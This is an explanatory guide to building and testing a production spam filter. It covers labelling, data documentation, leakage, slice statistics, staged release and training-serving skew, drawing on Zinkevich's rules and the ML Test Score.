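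The 10,000 messages are an unbiased sample, but their labels are unbiased only if people report spam reliably. If recipients report only half of the spam, the other 250 spam messages go into training labelled as legitimate. The reports may also be skewed, since people probably recognise crude scams more often than clever ones. Delivering the 375 extra messages also raises an ethical problem, because some may be attempts at fraud. Zinkevich calls the loss a small short-term sacrifice and doesn't discuss whether to tell the recipients. The company could keep blocking the most dangerous messages in the held-out traffic, but the sample would then contain none of them.

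### Getting reliable labels

If users don't report reliably, the company can pay people to label the held-out messages. SE-ML's *Ensure Data Labelling is Performed in a Strictly Controlled Process* recommends that a second team member review every label. The guide rates this practice as basic, but it takes a lot of work. Labelling 10,000 messages a day at ten seconds each would take about 28 hours, and a full second review would double that, so the company would need seven people labelling for eight hours every day.

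A second reviewer can't fix a vague definition. In *CroissantMiner* (Arda, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026), a language model filled in 30 facts about each of 102 dataset papers, and 22 volunteers then checked its answers. At least three people rated each answer, and they agreed unanimously on 61.5% of them. Agreement about the dataset's publisher was slightly worse than chance, because some raters took "publisher" to mean the website hosting the data and others took it to mean the conference or the researchers' employer. The spam filter's labellers would have the same trouble with a newsletter that someone signed up for and forgot, so the team has to decide whether that counts as spam before anyone starts labelling.

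The ML Test Score mostly assumes that labels exist. Breck and colleagues describe one group whose data was too diverse to label by hand. The group labelled its data with a simple heuristic and trained a model on the result, and human raters judged the model to be much better than the heuristic. Breck and colleagues admit that their tests don't cover the heuristic. The same gap now affects teams that use a language model to produce labels. In *CroissantMiner*, raters marked the model's answer as partly or wholly wrong in 16.6% of ratings, and they may have missed other errors because they saw the answer before checking the paper.

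SE-ML's page has no advice on who should label data, what to pay them or how to settle disagreements. A formal standard, BSI's *Artificial intelligence data quality for analytics and machine learning*, gives organisations guidance on labelling training data.

### Restricting access and deleting data

The filter's training data consists of private messages, and every copy increases the risk of a leak. Breck and colleagues recommend controlling access to the pipeline's data as tightly as access to the raw user data, and allowing enough time for privacy work when a new feature uses sensitive data. They say privacy should always take precedence, even if this work slows the team down. SE-ML's catalogue includes making datasets available on shared infrastructure. This is sensible for weather records, but sharing messages this way needs strict limits.

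When a user asks the company to delete their data, the deletion must also cover the training data and any model trained on it. Breck and colleagues tell teams to test this but don't explain how. The messaging company could create a dummy account, send some distinctive messages, delete the account, and check that the messages are gone from the next training set. If the filter retrains daily, the live model will stop depending on them within about a day. If it retrains once a year, the team must either retrain early or keep using a model trained on deleted data. The team also needs to check saved versions of old datasets, which SE-ML recommends keeping, because they may still contain the messages.

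### Rules written for linear models

Rules 17 and 19 to 21 are more dated than the rest. They suit a team that designs features by hand and feeds them to a linear model, which computes a weighted sum of the features. Such a model can't find combinations of features by itself, so Rule 20 describes how to build them. A team can split a number such as age into ranges, or cross two columns to get features such as "male and Canadian".

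Rule 21 is that the number of weights a linear model can learn is roughly proportional to the amount of data. Zinkevich suggests a dozen features for 1,000 examples, perhaps 100,000 features for ten million examples, and ten million features for a billion examples, or about one feature per 100 examples. Rule 17 is to build the first version without learned features, which are features that another model or the model itself produces. One reason is that a deep network can end up with different weights each time it trains, which makes it hard to tell whether a change helped.

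Teams working with text, images or sound now usually start from a network that has already learned its own features from someone else's training, then fine-tune it by training it further on their own examples. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, counted 1.9 million models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, in August 2025. Because such a network has already learned most of what it needs, a team can fine-tune one with hundreds of millions of weights on a few thousand labelled messages, and the ratio in Rule 21 doesn't apply. Hand-built features are still common for data in tables, such as account ages and payment histories. The filter would probably use a network for the message and hand-built features for the sender.

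Rule 17's warning about outside systems matters more now than when Zinkevich wrote it. An outside system has its own objective, a snapshot of it goes out of date, and updates can change the meaning of its outputs. The same is true of a borrowed network. The filter's team should use a fixed version of the network and retrain its own model whenever it changes that version.

The teams with image and audio data who found many of the data tests inapplicable were partly right, since a schema can specify little about a single pixel. For such data, Breck and colleagues suggest analysing which parts of an input affect the prediction. This can reveal that a model relies on the background, for example when every diseased leaf was photographed on the same table. The tests for access and deletion still apply to images and audio.

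### When nobody has collected the data yet

Many teams have no product logs like Google's to learn from. For *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (2021), Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues interviewed 53 people in India, the United States and four African countries in 2020. Most were building AI for areas where errors can do serious harm, such as health, farming and road safety, and 74% of them had to collect data from scratch.

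The researchers looked for "data cascades", in which an early problem with data leads to further problems later. They found that 92% of the interviewees had experienced at least one and 45.3% two or more. They traced these to four causes:

| Cause | Share of interviewees | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unstable physical conditions | 54.7% | Weather moved the cameras that detected traffic violations |
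| Too little knowledge of the subject | 43.4% | A model predicted poaching sites from data that lacked most attacks |
| Conflicting incentives | 32.1% | Field partners left a GPS app recording hourly instead of every five minutes |
| Poor documentation | 20.8% | A robotics team lost four months of medical data |

Cascades from physical conditions could take two or three years to appear, usually once the system was in use. A schema might have caught the GPS error, but most of these problems began with people. A community health worker in India said that good data collection had never raised their salary of 3,000 rupees a month. Some field workers reportedly made data up. Paying them more for data sometimes skewed it, because they collected too many examples of some things. One project got better data by showing its field partners live indicators of data quality.

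The percentages come from interviews, and the researchers recruited partly through their own contacts, so the figures don't show how common cascades are across the industry. The study also predates the spread of large language models. It is still good evidence that data can fail for reasons that none of the seven data tests cover.

### Recording where data came from

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every dataset come with a document like the datasheet for an electronic component. The document has seven groups of questions. The filter's team might answer some of them as follows.

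| Group | Example question | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Who created the dataset, and why? | The anti-spam team, to train the filter |
| Composition | Is any of it confidential? | Yes, all of it is private messages |
| Collection | Did people consent, and can they withdraw? | They accepted the terms of service and can't withdraw |
| Preprocessing and labelling | Is the raw data available? | For 90 days |
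| Uses | What should nobody use it for? | Ranking people's contacts |
| Distribution | Who outside the company receives it? | A labelling contractor |
| Maintenance | Who corrects errors? | Nobody yet |

"Datasheets for Datasets" recommends that teams read all its questions before collecting any data, while they can still change their plans. An early draft had a separate section on law and ethics, but product teams tended to avoid answering its questions, so Gebru and colleagues moved them into the other sections. Gebru and colleagues also oppose automating datasheets, because they want dataset creators to think about what they are doing.

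Datasheets take time to write and can expose a company to legal risk. Data that changes constantly, like the filter's, needs different questions, such as how many messages arrive per second instead of how many there are. A datasheet can also be inaccurate. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) found two datasets whose descriptions implied that native speakers had written them, but their methods sections contradicted this. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) proposes adding some questions on security. The filter's team would need these, since spammers could open accounts and report legitimate messages as spam.

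*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that companies refuse to register any training dataset without a datasheet. In practice, dataset documentation is often far from complete. Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin checked the web pages of 100 popular datasets for *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025, first published in 2023). They found that 95 pages described earlier uses of the data, but only 19 showed when it was collected and eight had information about who collected it. Of the 38 datasets about people, only two had any information about consent. Creators mostly provided the information that the hosting site had fields for.

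More recent evidence shows similar gaps. Arda and colleagues looked for 30 facts in each of 602 dataset papers and found an average of 64% of them. Over 90% of the papers described uses and limitations, but fewer than a quarter gave the collection period. A language model produced most of the records behind these figures without human review, and the missing facts may appear outside the papers. In medical imaging, *VIDS* (2026) gave four well-known datasets an average score of 8% for recording who made each annotation, when and with what tool. Low scores are unsurprising because *VIDS* was measuring the datasets against a new standard it proposed, but three of the four recorded none of this information for individual annotations.

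*From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) notes that organisations often give people no incentive to write such documents. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, now provides one by requiring responsible-AI information in a machine-readable format with every dataset submitted in 2026. Arda and colleagues built a tool that drafts this information from a paper. The tool saves work, but it skips the reflection that Gebru and colleagues wanted and can't recover a collection date that nobody wrote down.

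Common open licences such as MIT let anyone reuse a dataset as long as the licence text and copyright notice stay with it. Jewitt and colleagues checked 1,015 datasets labelled with these licences and found that 96.5% lacked the full licence text and only 2.3% had both the text and a copyright notice. By comparison, 74.2% of the software applications they checked had both. A company that trains on a dataset without them may therefore be unable to show that it had permission.

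Teams that fine-tune or rent a large model usually can't find out what data it was trained on. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on what they disclose, including their data sources and the instructions they give data workers. Training data was among the topics they disclosed least about. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 41, although many of the criteria and some of the companies were also different. IBM scored 95 overall, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14, so a team that needs this information has some choice of supplier.

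## Testing a model before release

The filter's team now has labelled messages and working features, and can train a model. It should run the fastest checks first, so that a typo in the code shows up within seconds rather than after a night of training. The ML Test Score has seven tests for the model and seven for the infrastructure. The last two infrastructure tests cover trying a model on a little live traffic and returning to the old one, so they belong to the release stage.

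### Checking the training code

A model specification is the code and settings that define a model and how it trains. Breck and colleagues recommend that teams review every specification and keep it in a shared repository, because engineers are tempted to run experiments from private copies. If an email filter starts blocking school newsletters, the engineer on duty needs the exact code behind the live model, perhaps to retrain it on corrected data.

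The team next runs a unit test that generates random input and trains the model on it for a single step, or one adjustment of the weights. This takes seconds and exposes many mistakes in calls to the machine learning library. It can't show whether the model learns anything, so the team also trains for a few steps on real messages and checks that the loss, the error that training should reduce, goes down. This second test would catch a program that moved every weight in the wrong direction, which the first would miss. The team can also train the model on a few dozen messages until it has memorised them. If the model can't memorise them, it or the training routine may have a bug, according to Google Cloud's *Guidelines for developing high quality ML solutions*.

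Breck and colleagues advise against "golden tests", which train a model partway and compare the result with a stored one. These tests break often, the cause is hard to find, and engineers are tempted to overwrite the stored result without investigating.

Many software engineers prefer to write a test before the code it checks. Google's course page *Production ML systems* explains that this is hard in machine learning because nobody knows before training what loss the model can reach. The team has to find that loss first and then test later versions against it.

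Ideally, training twice on the same data produces identical models. An engineer who rewrites the link counter to run faster can then retrain the filter and confirm that nothing else changed. In practice, training often starts from random weights, and parallel processes may take the data in an unpredictable order. Fixing the random seed removes only some of this variation, so Google also recommends averaging several runs. If the filters from five runs on the same data block between 1.9% and 2.1% of legitimate messages, a 0.1-point change in a single run with a new feature may be random variation.

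An integration test runs the whole pipeline, from raw data to a model ready to serve. If the feature program renames "links" to "link_count" and the training program fills the missing "links" column with zeros, both programs still pass their own tests, but the model trains without link data. The integration test catches this only if it checks the quality of the resulting model, as Breck and colleagues require. A full run is slow, so a team can run a quick version on part of the data after every change and the full version in the background.

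### Starting with a model that people can debug

Zinkevich's Rule 14 is to start with an interpretable model, such as logistic regression, the technical name for the simple weighted-sum model described at the start. Training such a model on log loss ends when no small change to any weight would reduce the total. For the weight of feature j, this means

Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢⱼ = 0,

where pᵢ is the predicted spam probability of message i, yᵢ is 1 for spam and 0 for a legitimate message, and xᵢⱼ is the value of the feature. Suppose the feature is 1 for messages with more than three links and 0 for the rest. Only messages with more than three links then count in the sum, so their predicted probabilities must add up to the number of them that are spam.

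Zinkevich calls such a group calibrated. The equality is exact only if training has converged without regularisation (a penalty on large weights), but it is usually close, so the team can use it as a check. If these messages get an average probability of 40% in training and 25% in the live service, the service may be counting links differently.

The fifth infrastructure test checks that an engineer can feed one example to the model and follow the computation step by step. When a clinic asks why the filter blocked its reminder, the engineer can see how much each feature added to the score. The steps are much harder to interpret in a deep network, but following them still helps to find numerical errors.

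### Comparing with something simpler

A program that labels every message legitimate is right 95% of the time. The filter makes 31,500 errors a day (12,500 missed spam messages and 19,000 wrongly blocked ones), so it is right 96.85% of the time. Their accuracy differs by less than two percentage points, even though the filter stops three-quarters of the spam and the program stops none. The team should instead compare them on the share of spam and the share of legitimate messages that each blocks.

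*Maturity Framework for Enhancing Machine Learning Quality* (2025) requires a model to beat a simple baseline. The baseline can be the hand-written rules the team already uses as its benchmark, or a linear model with very few features. A complex model that loses to the baseline probably has a fault in its pipeline. If a linear model blocks 73% of spam and a neural network blocks 75% without wrongly blocking more messages, the network stops an extra 1,000 spam messages a day, and the team can decide whether that justifies maintaining it.

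The comparison is fair only if the team tunes the hyperparameters of both models. These are settings chosen before training, such as the size of each adjustment to the weights. The ML Test Score requires a systematic search for good values, which can also uncover hidden reliability problems. Google Cloud recommends choosing the values on a separate validation set and saving the test set for the final evaluation. If a team tries 200 settings and reports the best test score, that score partly reflects luck.

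### Testing on later messages

Rule 33 is to test a model on data from after its training period. If the filter trains on messages up to 5 January, the team tests it on messages from 6 January onwards, because the live filter will only receive messages newer than its training data. Zinkevich expects results on the new data to be somewhat worse, but not radically worse. The share of spam can change from day to day, so he compares the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a random spam message gets a higher score than a random legitimate one.

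The usual alternative is to set aside some messages at random for the test. But spam comes in campaigns. If a spammer sends 400 near-identical messages in a week and the team sets aside a fifth of its data, about 320 of them go into training and 80 into the test. The filter will easily catch those 80, even if it would have missed the whole campaign on its first day.

*TESSERACT* (2024) describes the same problem in malware research. Researchers often use cross-validation, which shuffles the data and uses each part in turn as the test set. This inflates the scores because variants of one malware family appear in both the training and test data. In most of the paper's comparisons, classifiers did worst in the realistic setting, where the training data predated the test data.

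Text-message spam changes in a similar way. *SpamDam* (2024) sorted spam by the date victims reported it and trained models on everything up to a given year. Models trained only on data up to 2012 or 2015 caught much less of the spam from 2018 and later. The size of the decline varies, though. In *LAMDA* (2025), Android malware detectors got sharply worse as the time since their training data grew, but on a second dataset the changes from year to year were modest.

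Those gaps are years long, while a filter that is retrained daily has a gap of about a day. The ML Test Score therefore recommends that each team measure how its model's quality falls with age by giving a small share of users older versions. An easier way would be to train models on data ending a day, a week, a month and a quarter ago and test them all on the same recent messages. Either method shows the team how often it needs to retrain.

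The choice of split can also change which model scores best. In *TabReD* (2024), the ranking of model types differed between random and time-based splits of the same data. Boosted decision trees, which combine many small trees of yes-or-no questions, did relatively better on the random splits, possibly by using clues about time that would not be available in live use.

### Data leakage

Data leakage is a false relationship between the features and the right answer, created by the way a team collected, sampled or processed its data. It usually makes a model look better in testing than it will be in use. In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) distinguish eight types, most of which the filter's team could easily run into.

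| Type of leakage | How it could affect the filter |
|---|---|
| Duplicates | Copies of one scam are in both the training and the test data |
| Shared preprocessing | The team duplicates spam messages to balance the data and only then splits it |
| Feature selection on all the data | The team uses the test messages when picking the most telling words |
| Illegitimate features | The model uses an "account suspended" flag |
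| Temporal leakage | Some training messages are later than the test messages |
| Biased test set | The team leaves out messages that its labellers disagreed about |

The suspension flag would do the most damage. Moderators suspend an account after people report it, so in last month's data nearly every spammer has the flag. But the sender of a new spam message usually doesn't have the flag yet. The filter would look almost perfect in tests and then let most spam through.

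In 2023 Kapoor and Narayanan counted 294 scientific papers with leakage in 17 fields. Their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had reached 648 papers in 30 fields by May 2024. The total doesn't show how common leakage is, because the list collects reviews that found errors. Kapoor and Narayanan consider the original count a lower bound, partly because most reviewers read the papers without checking the code. In computer security, the field closest to spam filtering, a review found pitfalls in 22 of 30 papers.

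They also reanalysed research on predicting civil wars. Every paper they reviewed that claimed complex models were far better than logistic regression had leakage. Once they corrected the errors, the complex models were not substantially better.

Companies have an advantage over scientists in detecting leakage because they can try a model on a small scale and see whether it works. If it fails, though, the work that went into it is wasted. None of the ML Test Score's 28 tests checks for leakage directly. Rule 33 of Google's Rules of Machine Learning prevents temporal leakage. Google Cloud warns about shared preprocessing and tells teams to compute statistics, such as averages for rescaling a feature, from the training data alone.

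Tools can find some of these errors. *LeakageDetector 2.0* (Truong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a code editor extension that detects overlapping data, shared preprocessing and repeated use of one test set. But the suspension flag looks like any other feature in the code. To recognize it as leakage, someone has to know when moderators set it, and Kapoor and Narayanan say that judging a feature takes knowledge of the subject. They propose a sheet of 21 questions that requires researchers to argue, point by point, that their model has no leakage.

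### Comparing with the current model

If a filter is already live, Rule 24 is to measure how much the new model's results differ from the live filter's before any user sees them. The team runs both models on the same messages, through the whole system, and counts the messages that only one of them blocks. If the count is very small, the team knows without a live experiment that the new model will change little. If it is large, the team has to make sure the change is good.

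Of 10,000 unfiltered messages, the current filter blocks 565, of which 375 are spam and 190 are legitimate. Suppose the new model also blocks 565, including 190 legitimate ones, but the two models have only 535 blocked messages in common. Each then blocks 30 messages that the other delivers. The totals are identical, but someone who reads those 60 messages may find that the new model has started blocking appointment reminders.

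Zinkevich adds that a model compared with itself should show little or no difference. If the same model blocks different messages on two runs, perhaps because one feature depends on the time of day, the team has to fix that before it can trust a comparison between two models.

### Checking slices

A slice is a subset of the data, such as one country or group of users, on which the team measures quality separately. Breck and colleagues describe a model whose accuracy rises by 1% worldwide but falls by 50% in one country. Such drops often happen because some training data arrived late or went missing. They suggest two kinds of limit for each slice, such as an error rate below 5% and a change of less than 1% from the previous model. A separate test for inclusion checks, for instance, whether predictions differ between groups of users, though the team still has to decide which differences are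 unfair.

The limits are only useful if the slice is large enough, and neither the ML Test Score nor Google Cloud's guidelines give a minimum size. Suppose one group of users sends 3% of the messages. It supplies 300 of a day's 10,000 held-out messages, of which about 285 are legitimate. If the filter wrongly blocks 2% of them, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.02 × 0.98 / 285) ≈ 0.016,

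or about 1.6 percentage points either way. The true rate could be anywhere from 0.4% to 3.6%, so the team can't check a limit of one point of change on this sample.

| Legitimate messages in the sample | Days of held-out traffic | Margin at a 2% rate |
|---|---|---|
| 285 from the group | 1 | 1.6 points |
| 1,750 from the group | 6 | 0.7 points |
| 3,000 from the group | 11 | 0.5 points |
| 9,500 from all users | 1 | 0.3 points |

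The team needs about 1,750 legitimate messages to have an 80% chance of noticing a rise from 2% to 3% in the share wrongly blocked, according to the formula in *Sample sizes required*, from the US standards institute NIST. This assumes that the team knows the old rate exactly. To measure the rate to within half a percentage point, it needs about 3,000. Zinkevich's remark that 10,000 examples are enough to measure performance quite accurately holds for wrongly blocked messages across the whole service, but not for this group. The group's spam is even harder to assess because the sample contains only 15 spam messages, so a measured rate of 75% would have a margin of error of about 22 percentage points.

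The usual formula is also unreliable when errors are few. If the filter blocks none of 100 legitimate messages, the formula gives a rate of 0% with no margin of error. The Wilson interval, which NIST's *Confidence intervals* sets out, puts the upper limit at 3.7%. For six errors in 285 messages, the Wilson interval runs from 1.0% to 4.5%, so the team can only just confirm that the group's rate is below 5%. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested such formulas on simulated language-model results. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, and they recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals instead. They also say a team should judge each sub-task by its own size, even when the whole test is large.

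Collecting messages for longer conflicts with Rule 33, which calls for testing a model on data newer than its training data. A filter that retrains every day has only one day of such messages. The team could keep this group's messages out of training for eleven days, but the model would then learn nothing from those messages.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends comparing language models on the same questions, and the same method makes a filter comparison more precise when the sample is small. Suppose the current filter wrongly blocks six of the 285 messages, and the new one blocks the same six and three more. Treating the results as two separate samples would give the increase of about one point a margin of error of roughly 2.6 points. Comparing the results message by message reduces the margin to about 1.2 points. This is still too wide to show that the new filter is worse, but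 the team can read the three messages on which the filters differ.

*A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) uses one statistical model to estimate performance for all groups, instead of evaluating each group separately. The paper reports reliable estimates even for groups with fewer than 25 observations.

Checking more slices produces more false alarms. If the team checks 40 slices and each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, it should expect two on average when nothing has changed. It can demand stronger evidence for each slice, but then it needs even more messages. *meval* (2025), a toolbox for medical imaging, includes corrections for this problem because most of the literature on evaluating models gives little guidance on subgroups.

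### Blocking a bad model

Zinkevich's Rule 9 is to check a model just before exporting it to the live service, and to hold it back if its results on held-out data are unreasonable or the team still has doubts about the data. Zinkevich explains that a problem with a model still in testing requires an email, while a problem with a live model may require waking an engineer. The ML Test Score requires an automated system that approves or rejects each model.

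That system needs two limits, one on how much worse a model can be than the previous one and one that stays fixed. The first catches sudden drops, and Breck and colleagues suggest making it tight, but it can miss a slow decline. If each release may block up to 0.2 percentage points more legitimate messages than the last, and each blocks 0.1 points more, ten releases will take the filter from 2% to 3% without any of them being rejected. A fixed limit, such as the 2% in the filter's requirement, prevents this. The documentation of TensorFlow, Google's machine learning library, describes settings for both kinds of limit.

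Zinkevich says that many teams check AUC before exporting a model. For the filter, the team should also measure how many messages the model blocks at the threshold the service uses. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can't show whether the old threshold still works after retraining.

An accurate model can still be unfit for the product. Google Cloud's guidelines recommend setting fixed limits on properties such as response time, for example 200 milliseconds, and rejecting any model that exceeds them. *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components* (2026) notes that testing is mostly limited to properties such as accuracy, and leaves out speed, resource use and robustness. One reason is that the people who build the model often aren't on the product team.

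All these checks depend on the assumption that better test results mean a better product. The ML Test Score recommends testing this assumption by giving a few users a deliberately worsened model. If a spam filter's log loss gets much worse but users report no more spam than before, log loss is a poor guide to their experience. The drawback is that some users get worse service during the experiment.

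### Working out the ML Test Score

A team earns half a point for each test that it runs by hand, provided it documents and shares the results, and a full point for each test that runs automatically and repeatedly. It adds up the points in each of the four sections, and the final score is the lowest of the four sums. The filter's team might have these results:

| Section | Automated tests | Manual tests | Sum |
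|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 4 | 1 | 4.5 |
| Model | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Infrastructure | 3 | 1 | 3.5 |
| Monitoring | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The filter scores 1 on Breck and colleagues' scale. A score above 0 and up to 1 means that a system is not totally untested but may have serious holes in its reliability. A score above 2 and up to 3 means "reasonably tested", and critical systems should score more than 3.

Breck and colleagues chose the minimum because they consider all four sections important. An average would give the filter a 3, which counts as reasonably tested, even though the team barely monitors it once it is live. They acknowledge one drawback, which is that an individual's work may not change the score. For example, automating the last manual data test would raise the data section to 5 but leave the overall score at 1, while automating the two monitoring tests would raise it to 2.

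All tests are worth the same because teams have different priorities and Breck and colleagues want any new test to count. The score also doesn't depend on how good a test is, so an automatic slice check on 285 messages earns a full point even though it would miss most of the changes it is meant to find.

Breck and colleagues interviewed 36 Google teams about the tests for the 2017 paper. They report that no test was in use at more than 80% of the teams, though on most tests at least half of the teams earned some points. Integration testing was much less common. Where teams had it, it often covered serving but not training, because training relied on improvised scripts and manual steps. A shared platform can help. Breck and colleagues scored an imaginary system built on TFX, Google's pipeline platform, and found it reasonably tested, but they had not yet measured any real TFX systems.

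Teams found gaps, including the thousand-line feature file without tests, just by answering the questions. One team with a worldwide service realised it couldn't tell if predictions were poor in a single country. A team working on speech was confident its system couldn't be biased, because it only received "vectors of numbers". When asked whether the system worked well for speakers of African American Vernacular English, the team paused for a long time and agreed it had work to do.

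The people who designed the score conducted these interviews themselves. The interviews took place at a company with a strong culture of testing, so adoption at other companies in 2017 was probably lower. Breck and colleagues say the scores matched other impressions of the same systems, but they don't report whether teams with high scores had fewer failures.

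## Releasing a model and monitoring it in use

A spam filter that passes every test on stored messages can still fail on live ones. Spam may have changed since the team collected its data, and the servers that run the filter may not match the software that trained it. The team can limit the harm by releasing the filter in stages, but it then has to keep checking the filter because many later faults don't produce an error message.

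### Releasing in stages

The team can begin with shadow running. The service sends a copy of every message to the new filter and records its decisions, but acts only on the current filter's decisions. SE-ML's *Enable Shadow Deployment* recommends this for any machine learning application in production. In *A Practical Guide to Maintaining Machine Learning in Production*, Yan suggests measuring response time, stability and error rate during the trial, and checking whether the new model produces more false positives or false negatives.

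Shadow running resembles Rule 24's comparison of two models, except that the new filter must handle live features and live traffic. It uses extra computing and doesn't reveal how users would react to the new filter. If the new filter would deliver a message that the current one blocks, users never receive that message and so can't report it.

The next stage is a canary release, in which the new filter starts making real decisions, but only for a small share of the traffic. Uber's *Continuous Integration and Deployment for Machine Learning Online Serving and Models* describes shadowing as duplicating traffic and a gradual rollout as splitting it between models.

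Suppose a fault makes the new filter block 3% of legitimate messages instead of 2%. If it handles 1% of the traffic, it will block about 660 of its 10,000 messages on the first day, while the current filter would have blocked about 565. Chance would rarely change the count by more than 50, so the team can spot the fault without labels. The fault blocks 95 extra legitimate messages that day, compared with 9,500 if the new filter had handled all the traffic.

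If nothing looks wrong, the team raises the share in steps, perhaps to 5%, 25% and then 100%. Breck and colleagues recommend a gradual increase but don't say how large the steps should be or how long to wait between them. The wait matters because some faults take time to appear. For example, a filter that mishandles party invitations might look fine from Monday to Thursday.

Canaries also catch mismatches between a model and the server that runs it. Teams often change their modelling code more frequently than their serving code. Breck and colleagues describe a library update that replaces an operation, a step in the model's computation, with a more efficient version. A newly trained model needs the new version, so a live server with the old library can't load it. If the team had released the model everywhere at once, every server with the old library would have failed. The team can catch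 this before the canary release by loading the model into the live serving software and running it on some real input.

Many of the 36 Google teams that Breck and colleagues interviewed used canaries, usually because their release software made it easy. One team without such software tried a canary once and found it so painful that they vowed never to do it again. Breck and colleagues warn against relying on canaries for faults that a unit or integration test could catch, since a canary reveals them long after somebody made the mistake.

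The team also needs to be able to roll back, or return quickly to an earlier model. Because engineers do this in emergencies, Breck and colleagues advise practising it when nothing is wrong. Yan recommends keeping at least seven earlier versions if there is room. The filter's team should save the blocking threshold with each version.

A rollback helps only if the model caused the problem. If another team has started recording account age in hours instead of days, the previous filter will receive the same wrong ages as the new one. The filter's team then has to repair the data or switch to its hand-written rules.

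### Training-serving skew

Zinkevich lists three causes of training-serving skew, the difference between a model's performance in training and in live use. The training and serving pipelines may handle data differently, the data may change between training and serving, or the model may influence the data it later learns from. Breck and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for features whose values differ between training and serving.

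The filter could easily have this problem with one of its most useful features, the number of messages a sender has sent that day. In live use, a counter supplies the number when a message arrives. For training, the pipeline takes it from a table that another program fills each night with the day's totals. Suppose a spammer opens an account in the morning and sends 600 messages by noon.

| Message | Count in training | Count in live use |
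|---|---|---|
| 1st | 600 | 0 |
| 301st | 600 | 300 |
| 501st | 600 | 500 |
| 600th | 600 | 599 |

If the filter needs a count of at least 500 to block these messages, it catches all 600 in testing, but in live use it delivers the first 500 and blocks only the last 100. Testing on later messages, as Rule 33 recommends, doesn't reveal the fault, because their counts come from the same nightly table.

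Rule 37 is to measure skew by splitting the total drop in performance into successive gaps. The filter's team might get these invented results:

| Messages | Spam blocked | Drop from previous row |
|---|---|---|
| Used in training | 84% | |
| Same period, held out of training | 82% | 2 points |
| Next day | 80% | 2 points |
| Live | 75% | 5 points |

A model fits the examples it has seen more closely than new ones, so its performance always drops somewhat from training to held-out data. Zinkevich says this drop isn't always bad. Some drop from held-out to next-day data is also normal, but a large one may mean that some features are time-sensitive, such as the web addresses in last week's scams. He advises teams to tune regularisation, the penalty on large weights, for the best next-day performance.

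Unlike the earlier drops, the last one probably comes from an engineering error, because a model should give exactly the same result for the same example in training and in serving. Here, the error lets through 2,500 extra spam messages a day. The team can find it without labels by taking messages that the live filter has scored, scoring them again with the same model in the training pipeline, and looking at any message whose two scores differ.

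Rule 29 is to save the features that the live model used and train on those. The filter would then learn from counts of 0, 300 and 599, the same values it receives in use. According to Zinkevich, YouTube switched its home page to this method, which significantly improved quality and simplified the code. A team that can't log every example should log a small fraction, to check that the features match in training and serving.

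Logging can't supply past values for a new feature, though. Reconstructing them from other stored data will probably require separate code, which brings back the risk of skew. The logs can also be poor. Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues (2026) found no systematic research on bad logging in machine learning systems, so they planned a study of 444 open-source projects, described in *Empirical Characterization of Logging Smells in Machine Learning Code*.

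In Rule 31, Zinkevich warns that if a system looks up data in the same table at serving and training time, the data may change in between. If the filter looks up how many people have saved a sender as a contact, that number may have risen by the time the team trains on the message. Again, logging the number at serving time avoids the problem. If the table changes slowly, a team can instead save an hourly or daily copy, but Zinkevich says this doesn't completely solve the problem.

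Rule 32 is to share code between the two pipelines where possible. This takes some design work, because serving handles one request at a time while training processes many examples together. Zinkevich suggests that each pipeline gather its information in its own way and store it in the same human-readable form. One shared program then converts the stored information into the model's input. He also advises against using different programming languages for training and serving. Shared code would prevent the two pipelines from counting links differently, but it wouldn't fix the message counts, because the nightly table and the live counter contain different numbers.

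Breck and colleagues recommend checking for skew continuously. The service attaches an identifier to each logged example so the team can match it with the same example in the training data. The team then counts how many features differ and, for each of those features, how many examples are affected. A weaker check compares summary statistics between the two sets, such as each feature's average and share of missing values.

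Breck and colleagues call the skew check perhaps the most important of their tests, and skew had caused problems in live systems for a wide range of teams. Yet the check was among those the teams had implemented least often. Breck and colleagues say this is partly because it is difficult to implement, and they suggest building it into a shared platform so that many teams benefit from the work.

### When a model shapes its own data

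The held-out traffic in Rule 34 addresses one form of feedback, in which a filter removes the spam it should be trained on. Ranking systems have other forms. Suppose the messaging company also recommends public channels. People click the first channel in a list more often just because it is first. A model trained on those clicks scores that channel higher, which keeps it at the top.

Rule 36 is to give the model the position as a feature and keep it separate from everything else. Ideally, the score is a sum of two terms:

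score = p(position) + c(content).

Suppose training gives the first position a value of 2 and the fifth a value of 0. A chess channel that appeared first has a content term of 1, and a gardening channel that appeared fifth has a content term of 1.5. Their scores in the training data are 3 and 1.5, which matches chess getting more clicks. When the service ranks channels for a new visitor, it doesn't know their positions yet, so it gives them all the same one. If that is first place, chess scores 3 and gardening 3.5, so gardening goes on top. Any other position would produce the same order, because it adds the same amount to both scores.

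This is why Zinkevich warns against combining position with content features. If first place added 2 to the chess channel's score and 1 to the gardening channel's, their order could depend on which position the service filled in. The method also needs data in which channels appear in different positions. If chess has always been first and gardening always fifth, it's impossible to tell from the clicks alone how much of the difference comes from position.

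In Rule 28, Zinkevich warns that two systems can behave identically in a short test but differently over time. In his example, a new app search system estimates the chance of a click from each app's history with the exact search phrase. It matches the current system in side-by-side comparisons and live experiments, but after the team launches it, new apps stop appearing. An app with no history can't get a high score, so it isn't shown and can't build a history. This didn't show up in the experiments because the old system was still showing new apps to other users and collecting clicks on them. To see the long-term behaviour, the team would have to train the new system only on data gathered while it was live, which Zinkevich calls very difficult.

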